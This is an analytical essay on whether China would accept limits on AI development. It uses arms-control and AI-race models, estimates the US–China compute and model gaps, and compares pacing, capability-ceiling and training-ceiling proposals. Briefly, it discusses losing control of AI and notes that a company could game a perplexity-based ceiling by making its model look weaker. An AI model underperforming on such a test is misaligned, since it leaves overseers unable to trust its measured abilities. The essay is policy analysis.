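Small nuclear powers often object to inspections more than to limits, as China did in the test-ban talks. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a formal explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state might secretly arm, and another wants to be sure that it has not. The first state can allow inspections or leave the second to rely on spies and satellites. Inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they may also reveal information that would help the second state in a war or an arms race.

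Inspections must therefore make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe, the two states cannot make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, a state that cheated would face the same response as if it had armed openly without an agreement. The agreement would leave neither state weaker and would save both the cost of arming. So fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control is rare. The explanation also requires that the inspecting state be unable to promise credibly that it won't misuse what it sees.

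Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This obstruction helped convince Washington that the programmes were still running. The naval limits of the 1920s avoided this problem because governments could count battleships through ordinary espionage.

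The theory also suggests why a small arsenal is hard to limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 weapons needs less intrusive inspection than a ban, because cheating on a ban would change the balance of power more. By the same logic, 100 hidden warheads would matter more under a limit of 320 than under a limit of 3,750, because they would add almost a third to the smaller force. That force would therefore need more intrusive inspection, but it would also be more endangered by revealing where its missiles were.

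AI data centres are hard to hide, so an inspection would give away little about their location, but it could reveal model designs, customers' data or efficient training methods. A lagging party that was making up for scarce chips with better algorithms might regard those methods as its most valuable secret. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier in closed states and at military sites than at civilian firms in open societies. They also expect inspectors to need more access when what they are looking for resembles ordinary civilian goods, as AI chips do. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that governments want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

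However, the lagging party need not be the one that is monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and the two agree that China will verify that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because most of the chips are there. China might also receive the previous generation of models. A lagging party could readily accept terms like these because they slow a leader that was widening its lead, provide compensation and expose few of the lagging party's own secrets.

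### When more stops helping

For many weapons, each additional unit is less useful than the last, an effect the arithmetic so far leaves out. Stafford and Trager observe that if two rivals have a hundred ships each, one more ship changes less than it would if each had only one. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because a country that can largely destroy its enemy even after being attacked gains little militarily from being able to do it twice.

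Suppose the lagging party needs 60 units to feel secure and sees little use in more. At 20 units it refuses a freeze. Growing at 40 percent a year, it reaches 60 in about 3.3 years, by which time the leader has 137. It can now accept a freeze, even though that would lock it in at less than half the leader's size. It could also have accepted the ratio limit of 150 for the leader and 90 for itself at the start, since 90 is more than it needs.

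This fits the view that China is building up its nuclear forces because it wants a secure deterrent, not parity. But if the leader built missile defences that raised the lagging party's requirement from 60 units to 100, the lagging party would take 4.8 years to reach 100 and would refuse the freeze until then.

Stafford and Trager doubt that AI has a comparable point at which a party has enough. They expect its returns to fall less steeply than those of extra warheads, because new AI technology brings new income and abilities. They add that returns might even rise sharply if AI became able to improve itself, but concede that nobody knows how much time and effort that would take. If they are right, the lagging party would never reach a level at which it could comfortably stop.

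The lack of a saturation point in AI makes a freeze harder to accept for a party that is catching up. It also makes falling further behind more dangerous, so a party that expected to lose ground would have a stronger reason to want a freeze than it would in a nuclear race. The lack of a saturation point therefore does not by itself favour refusal.

### How a party that is behind treats risk

This arithmetic leaves out the possibility that the race itself could harm both parties, which is the usual reason for proposing limits on AI. Formal models of AI races include that danger. In an early one, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In this model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than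 skill, which is when a weaker team has most to gain from recklessness. The danger also rises when the teams know more about one another.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another draft paper, models a race over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology that offers a decisive advantage. At each step, a state can wait, or it can deploy a version that is either safer or more powerful. The winner gets a payoff of 0, and the loser gets a payoff between −1 and 0, the size of which is called enmity. A disaster gives both states −1, so it is always worse than losing the race.

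In this model, a lagging state gambles if enmity is high and its cruder technology has a reasonable chance of working. It holds back if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, or if it does not greatly mind losing. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the lagging state can hold back once each all-out attempt carries more than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare the lagging state to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a short cut.

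If such a state catches up, the race can become safer, because the state can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. A freeze could instead keep a hostile and capable rival at the distance where it has the most to gain from breaking the agreement and rushing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two unequal states would both pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically useful thinking. They set the value of winning safely at 1. A state that races gains a speed advantage over one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI. Both states would then suffer a loss of C, which can be greater than 1. The 15 percent is an assumption loosely based on surveys of experts.

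Their formulas show why racing tempts the lagging state more. Take a contest in which the winner gets everything and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike. By racing while its rival paused, the leader could raise its chance from 88 to 97 percent. The lagging state could raise its own from 12 to 38 percent. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, the results are:

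| Cost of losing control (C), relative to a safe win | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.4 | Both race |
| About 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses and the lagging state races |
| Above about 3.6 | Both pause |

The lagging state therefore has to see the danger as much more serious before it will stop. That threshold would be lower if losing were less painful. If the loser kept benefits worth 0.3, the lagging state would join a pause once C reached about 2.2. This suggests that a leader could make a pause more attractive by sharing what it gains from AI, if its promise to share were credible. The game has only one round, though, so it cannot represent a state that is willing to wait because it expects to catch up.

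*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to modelling the pacing that AI companies' leaders called for in September 2026. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI does at full speed. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

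If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable and all-out racing no longer is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When they pace, the lagging firm first goes at full speed until it draws level. The leader may race a little further, then slows or stops and waits. Once the two are level and safety research has caught up, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

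Waiting makes sense for the leader only if its rival will slow down afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival never slows earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it waits and 0.3448 if it races immediately. The lagging firm also has a reason not to slow too early, because that would make the leader's wait longer and more expensive.

Pacing of this kind works like an equal ceiling that rises over time, so the lagging party can catch up. An agreement that let both parties advance but kept the gap between them would work more like a freeze, and Fudenberg and Koh's result gives no reason to think the lagging party would welcome it. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

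This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing more about rivals raises the danger. But the teams in that older model choose their level of safety only once, so they mainly use knowledge of a rival to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching their rivals and respond. Governments that monitored each other under a treaty would be more like those firms.

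Gan models a pause between the United States and China that preserves the gap between them. Both countries gain because the pause cuts development costs and the risk of catastrophe while leaving each with the same share of strategic control. This is one way out of the deadlock over relative standing, but it relies on Gan's assumptions about payoffs, and a country that expected its share to grow would have to give up that growth. The agreement also gets harder to police because compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would need less and less time to reach the frontier at which development was paused.

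There is little evidence on whether people behave as these models suppose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired volunteers in a game where each player repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied.

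Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and neither did players' attitudes to risk. Looking through the data afterwards, they found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. However, the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. In their analysis of 338 players, the effect of race position after two safe choices was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people take more risks when they are behind.

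### Does slowing everyone down help China?

The same arithmetic can be used to test an argument that Dodge and Hochberg made in July 2026 for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research group. They argue that China wants AI limits because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down while it sped up. They also expect China to cheat, because the American legal system would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not.

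Being behind matters less to this argument than it appears to. China can speed up while others slow down only if the limit binds only one side. In the example, that means holding the leader at 100 units while the lagging party keeps growing. A fast-growing party then draws level in 4.8 years instead of 6.7, and a slow-growing one in 17 years instead of never. Any government would like a treaty that bound only its rival, and a leader that could cheat without being caught would also gain from a treaty.

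A freeze that both sides kept would improve China's relative position only if China would otherwise have fallen further behind. Dodge and Hochberg don't say whether they expect that. But in the section that Claude largely wrote, they cite estimates that Western control over key chip technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. A Chinese government that believed this might expect to lose ground for a while and then regain it.

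Such a government could want a temporary freeze and reject a permanent one. Suppose the lagging party in the example advances more slowly than its rival for five years and faster after that. With no agreement, the gap reaches 17 to one before the party starts catching up, and it draws level in about the 17th year. A freeze for the first five years would hold the gap at five to one, and the party would draw level in about the 12th year. The length of an agreement can therefore decide whether a lagging party accepts it, even if the limits are the same.

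The claim about cheating depends on whether inspection can work. Dodge and Hochberg think that inspectors could not meaningfully check computing time, models or engineering talent, and they point to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a long record of Soviet violations. If they are right about inspection, their warning is sound. But Coe and Vaynman's result means that a strong temptation to cheat rules out a deal only if any inspection good enough to catch cheating would also reveal more than a government could safely allow.

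Dodge and Hochberg also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful arms control between hostile powers is politically impossible. But an analysis in War on the Rocks of a broader range of cases found that governments have achieved it in tense periods as well as calm ones. China would look for an advantage, but *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) treats advantage as one of three ordinary aims, along with disarmament and stability, and shows that the Nixon administration combined them in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A treaty that helped China's relative position could still be worth signing for the United States if it sufficiently reduced a danger to both countries.

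Being behind is not enough to make a government want limits. The Soviet Union was behind in 1964 and did not accept the freeze, and China was behind in 2020 and was not eager to talk. McGuire's forecast fits the model better than one based only on being behind, because it ties China's answer to whether the American lead is shrinking or growing.

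## How large the US–China AI gap is, and which limits would freeze it

The size of the American lead in AI depends on what one measures. The United States has roughly nine times as much AI compute as China, and that lead is probably widening. But the best Chinese models trail the best publicly available American ones by only a few months. Talks about chips would therefore start from a very different gap than talks about model capabilities, and an agreement that froze one gap might let the other close.

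### Counting the chips

Researchers measure AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak number of operations per second, at the low numerical precision common in AI, divided by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.76 H100s and Nvidia's newer B200 about 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, so it overrates chips that are weak in either. So little is publicly known about China's total that ChinaTalk could only hope the US government has a credible secret estimate.

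*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on public data about more than 500 systems worldwide, put the American share of their performance at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. By October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't prove that the gap nearly doubled in 18 months.

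The most detailed public estimate covers a single site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it from satellite images for the research group Epoch AI, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. From the size and number of cooling units on the other four finished buildings, they worked out how much heat they could shed and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Water vapour above a tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

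Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to estimate which chips were inside Horinger. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The method resembles the one Kristensen and Korda use to estimate Chinese warheads, and it is also uncertain. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. They think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

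| What one compares | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 5 to 1 |
| All AI compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | 14 to 1 |
| Compute in new chips from Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 25 to 1 |

The last ratio, from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), compares a year's production, whereas the others compare what the countries already have. If new chips arrive at 25 to one while the existing stock stands at nine to one, the stock ratio will rise. But it will rise more slowly than those numbers suggest, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only source of chips.

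Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the AI model Claude, cites a similar figure for 2026 and projects that Huawei's output will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent in 2027. The gap between the largest sites is also widening. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the projection is right and the trend continues, Horinger will go from having 7 percent of the largest data centre's computing power to about 3 percent.

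Other forecasts are less one-sided. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these advantages puts Huawei's output at a smaller fraction of Nvidia's than the 25-to-one estimate does, but that fraction roughly doubles by 2028, to about 1 percent.

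China can also use chips that it neither makes nor houses. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign compute that Chinese customers rent at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity. American policy could also quickly change how much compute China has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

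### Comparing the models

A time lag measures how long ago the leader's best model was as good as the follower's best model is now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores compiled by the company Artificial Analysis to calculate that, on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a lag about twice as long in cybersecurity.

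Both comparisons measure the gap between open and closed models, which matches the US–China gap only because the best open model is Chinese. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves. If so, China may be closer to the US than these lags imply.

Qi (2026), in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2026 found a 2.7 percent performance gap between the top American and Chinese models, which had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. It's hard to know how much a 2.7 percent difference matters. Two models can score within a few points on an easy test even if one is far better at difficult work. The percentage also doesn't show how long China would need to close the gap, which matters more to a government deciding whether to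 accept a freeze.

### Why nine times the chips buys only a few months

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a country with one-ninth of the leader's compute would be ln 9 ÷ ln 4.1 years behind, or about 19 months. A three-month lag corresponds to only a 1.4-fold difference, so Chinese developers are doing about as well as if they had 70 percent of the leader's compute, though they have about 11 percent.

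Part of the explanation is that a national total doesn't measure how much compute goes into training one model. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and several companies share the American total. If five of them split it equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a Chinese project that pooled China's whole supply. China hasn't pooled its compute this way, but Parrack considers the possibility as an objection to relying on the American lead in compute.

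Chinese developers have also become good at getting results from limited hardware, though this probably explains less than people assume. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that the chip restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much compute for the same results, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Anthropic says that finding efficient methods takes many experiments, which need compute, so more chips should eventually bring better algorithms.

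But developers don't have to discover every method themselves. Researchers publish many of their results, so a company that reads about a successful method can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Companies can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close by doing this on a large scale and by finding ways around the export controls. Anthropic sells the kind of model they would be copying and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. *America First*, a self-described speculative essay, points out that nobody has measured how much of each foreign release derives from what American models have already made public.

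Public rankings also omit models that companies have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, so customers could compare Chinese models only with weaker American ones. The real gap at the frontier is therefore probably wider than three months, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

The gap between public models narrowed until at least the summer of 2026, and several observers now expect it to widen. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and distillation had kept Chinese companies close. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved against all three. Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months, growing to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both made their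 predictions within weeks of the new restrictions. If they are right, China will soon be losing ground in models as well as in chips, which would give it more reason to accept a freeze.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

The calls for pacing in the autumn of 2026 began with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

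The size of that lead limits how far the plan can go without China. In *The Race to What?*, a critical reply, Bauschard (2026) summarises Amodei's position as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but by Raschka's figure the public lead is only three months.

In May, Anthropic had described a lead long enough for Amodei's purpose. *2028* argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier capabilities, and that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the American advantage is large. Together, the two documents tie safety to China's disadvantage, because the further behind China is, the longer American companies can wait. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the plan works best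 if China falls further behind first.

Without an agreement, Amodei's plan is a voluntary slowdown by the leading party, and it lets the lagging party catch up by however long the leader waits. Export controls slow that catching up by limiting China's access to chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He doesn't propose a number for China, so his third step could become a freeze or an equal ceiling. But if the controls stayed in place, even an equal ceiling on compute would give China little, because China could not buy the chips to reach it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) doubts that China would agree to any pacing deal that made it permanently second, and wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

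Parrack disagrees that a short lead leaves so little time, arguing that the real American advantage is the nine-to-one lead in compute, not a few months of research. More compute allows more experiments and, as AI improves, more AI researchers working at once, so the United States could slow down and still recover quickly. This argument depends on the export controls holding, and Parrack acknowledges the risk that they won't.

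Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

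Suppose an American company produces a new model every six months, and a 75-day wait delays the next one by the full 75 days. A rival that did not wait would gain 75 days with each generation, erasing a three-month lead by the second. With a 14-day wait, erasing that lead would take seven generations. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

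If China adopted the same rule, the effect might be reversed. The wait is the biggest setback for whoever has the AI that is best at AI research, currently the American companies. Amodei says that AI's growing ability to build its successors is the main reason progress sped up in the summer of 2026. A leader that can compound its advantage this way could pull far ahead, and a mutual wait would slow the leader more than the lagging party. Both countries could keep advancing and China could still catch up, so the wait would be neither a freeze nor a ceiling.

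The wait would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can't tell which model is writing a company's code by counting chips, so they would need the kind of access that Amodei's embedded evaluators have. Those evaluators examine training methods as well as finished models, and American companies that fear Chinese copying would guard their methods as closely as Chinese companies would.

### OpenAI's ceiling on capability

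On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a different proposal from two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They suggested that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

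A limit of this kind sets an equal ceiling that rises in steps and restricts what a model can do rather than what a company owns. If the leader stopped at the ceiling, a rival three months behind would catch up in about three months at its previous pace, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if each company could pass a level as soon as its own safeguards were ready, a leader that was also ahead in safety research might move on before anyone caught up.

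For a yardstick, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For a passage of N pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gave every correct next piece of text a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

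This yardstick would suit a country that guards its secrets, because inspectors could run the test without learning how a company had trained its model or where it kept its chips. But they could test only the models they knew about, and a company could keep a stronger one secret.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Under a ceiling, a company would cheat by making its model look worse than it was, whereas with benchmarks the usual temptation is to make it look better.

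Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing a task well. That training can make a model much better at tasks such as programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in ability. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, so a ceiling on perplexity alone might let the country with more compute extend its lead without the test detecting it.

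### A ceiling on training

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would limit further training to 10^23 operations. The limit is the same for every country and is far below what either China or the United States can already do.

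A training ceiling of 10^23 operations is so low that the Horinger site might reach it in an hour. Epoch AI puts the site's peak speed at 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, at which the work would take a little over ten minutes, but real training runs well below peak speed. Colossus 2 could do the same work in about a fourteenth of the time, but finishing in minutes instead of an hour would gain the United States nothing under a treaty that then required both countries to stop. For training, the ceiling would remove nearly all of the American advantage in compute.

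The effect on the models would be different, because companies could keep using the ones they already had, and the American ones are better. China could do only a little more training to improve its own. It might narrow the gap by distilling American models, which takes much less compute than training from scratch, but the large training runs that used to let it catch up would be illegal. So although the draft sets an equal ceiling on compute, it comes close to freezing the capability gap at its size on the day the draft takes effect.

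Inspection under the draft would be broad because its threshold is only 16 H100s. Horinger has about 5,000 times that much compute. Inspectors would have to visit almost every serious AI facility in both countries and find out what each was computing. Satellites can already find the largest sites, but the low threshold would also open to inspection small laboratories whose location and purpose may be unknown to outsiders.

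Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that independent experts test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. Companies could exceed the threshold if their models passed, so the rule would not cap training compute. If China adopted the same rule, fewer Chinese than American models would reach the threshold, as long as Chinese developers trained with less compute.

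Some supporters of the draft treaty think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, argues that making superintelligence safe needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate either the draft treaty or the project's Plan A. If China refused and kept racing, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

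The order of these steps matters to the country that is behind. If the United States paused first and negotiations took three months, China could catch up with the best public American models before a freeze began. China would then give up much less by signing a freeze than it would today. *2028* recommends nearly the reverse order, in which the United States first secures a long lead and then negotiates.

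### When chips and capabilities give opposite answers

A simple freeze on the number of chips would be the nearest equivalent to the warhead freeze that Washington seemed to want in 2020, though none of these proposals takes that form. It would hold China at about one-ninth of American compute, a slightly larger share than the one-twelfth of the American warhead stockpile that China had in 2020. But it would not stop China's models from improving. With no new chips on either side, progress would come mainly from better algorithms, which spread through publication and imitation, so China might equal the best American model while remaining far behind in compute.

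A freeze on capability would instead hold the gap between the best American and Chinese models at a few months, but let American companies keep buying chips. Those chips would still matter, because compute determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If the two countries had equally good models and the present ratio of chips, the United States could run nine AI programmers or weapons designers for every one China ran, and that ratio could keep growing.

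| Proposal | Kind of limit | Could the lagging party catch up? | What inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing with export controls | A slowdown by the leader, no longer than its lead | Partly, but the aim is to keep the United States ahead | Training methods inside American companies |
| A 60-to-90-day wait in both countries | A speed limit on AI that builds AI | Yes | How companies use their unreleased models |
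| OpenAI's limits on capability | An equal ceiling that rises in steps | Yes in model quality, not in the number of copies | Test results for every strong model |
| The 2025 draft treaty | An equal ceiling on training, well below present levels | Only through small amounts of training | The location and use of nearly all AI chips |
| A freeze on chips | A freeze | Perhaps in model quality, not in compute | How many chips each country has |

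China's best choice among these limits depends on what it wants AI for. If it mainly feared a sudden American breakthrough, such as a model that could disable its defences, it would gain most from a ceiling on capability. If it wanted to use AI throughout its factories and armed forces, it would care more about chips and find a compute freeze much harder to accept.

Counting rules could change the answer again, as they did for bombers under New START. If a treaty counted chips by location, the million H100-equivalents that Chinese customers rent abroad would count toward other countries' totals, and China could keep renting above its own limit. If it counted them by user, the gap would look much smaller, but a freeze would also stop the growth in rentals that China is relying on. A limit on capability would likewise have to specify whether it covers unreleased models. A freeze based on public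 models would let American companies keep any stronger models they had not released, and China could find out how strong those were only by sending inspectors into American laboratories. Neither country has built the means for such inspections. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing them.

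## How China has responded to AI talks and calls to slow down

The United States and China have discussed AI on and off since May 2024. China has agreed to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, to discuss AI risks with the United States, and to set up a channel between the two countries for reporting AI accidents. It has not agreed to slow down, and Chinese government advisers have argued against doing so. But no government appears to have formally proposed to China a numerical limit on chips, training or capability, and the published accounts of these talks don't mention one. Predictions of how China would respond to such a proposal therefore have to be based on its responses to other requests.

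### Geneva and the promise about nuclear weapons

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024. According to *MAD problem* (2026), a magazine article, the United States sent senior security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials. The article cites people familiar with the talks who said the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips. McGuire says only that the Chinese diplomats complained about the controls.

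The difference matters because a delegation can complain about chips and still discuss safety, whereas a precondition stops the discussion. Both accounts come from the American side, and McGuire worked for the administration that held the talks. But both accounts agree that the Chinese delegation cared mainly about access to chips.

In 2020, Fu Cong wanted the United States to reduce its arsenal to China's level. In Geneva, by these accounts, China instead wanted the United States to stop preventing it from buying more computing power, and did not ask the United States to give up any of its own. Export controls already limit only the lagging party, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should discuss further restraint while the controls remained in force.

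In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either country to give up chips or warheads or to admit inspectors. McGuire calls it sensible but doubts that it can serve as a model, because he sees no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly forgo.

Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the two countries can build on their promise by extending it to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules for assessing risk. But he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communication systems unrealistic, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. So he expects the two governments to keep using AI even in this field, where they have already reached some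 agreement.

### What the Beijing summit agreed

After Geneva, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. Trump and Xi promised to "work together" on AI when they met in South Korea in October 2025. During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments.

China's foreign ministry reported a "constructive exchange" but gave no agenda. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. This would hold back third parties, much as the 1996 test ban would have held back India, without requiring either government to slow its own work. That makes it an easier subject than a limit on the two countries themselves.

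It could still disadvantage China more than the United States. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the people Bessent wants to keep them from can download them. American officials already see this as a particular risk, according to *MAD problem*. Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned on the day the summit talks began that security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

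Cai wanted cooperation on cyberattacks, fraud, autonomous systems that escape control, and warnings in a crisis. But she said China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested narrower work, such as exchanging methods for testing models and rehearsing AI emergencies. She worried that a malfunctioning AI system might look like a deliberate attack. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

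These proposals are all risk-reduction measures, meant to lower the danger of accidents and misunderstandings without capping anyone's chips or capabilities. Fu offered to discuss risk-reduction measures in 2020 while refusing to negotiate over warheads.

### A call to slow down, with chip controls attached

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published the essay that began that autumn's calls to slow AI development. It also asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon endorsed the call to slow down.

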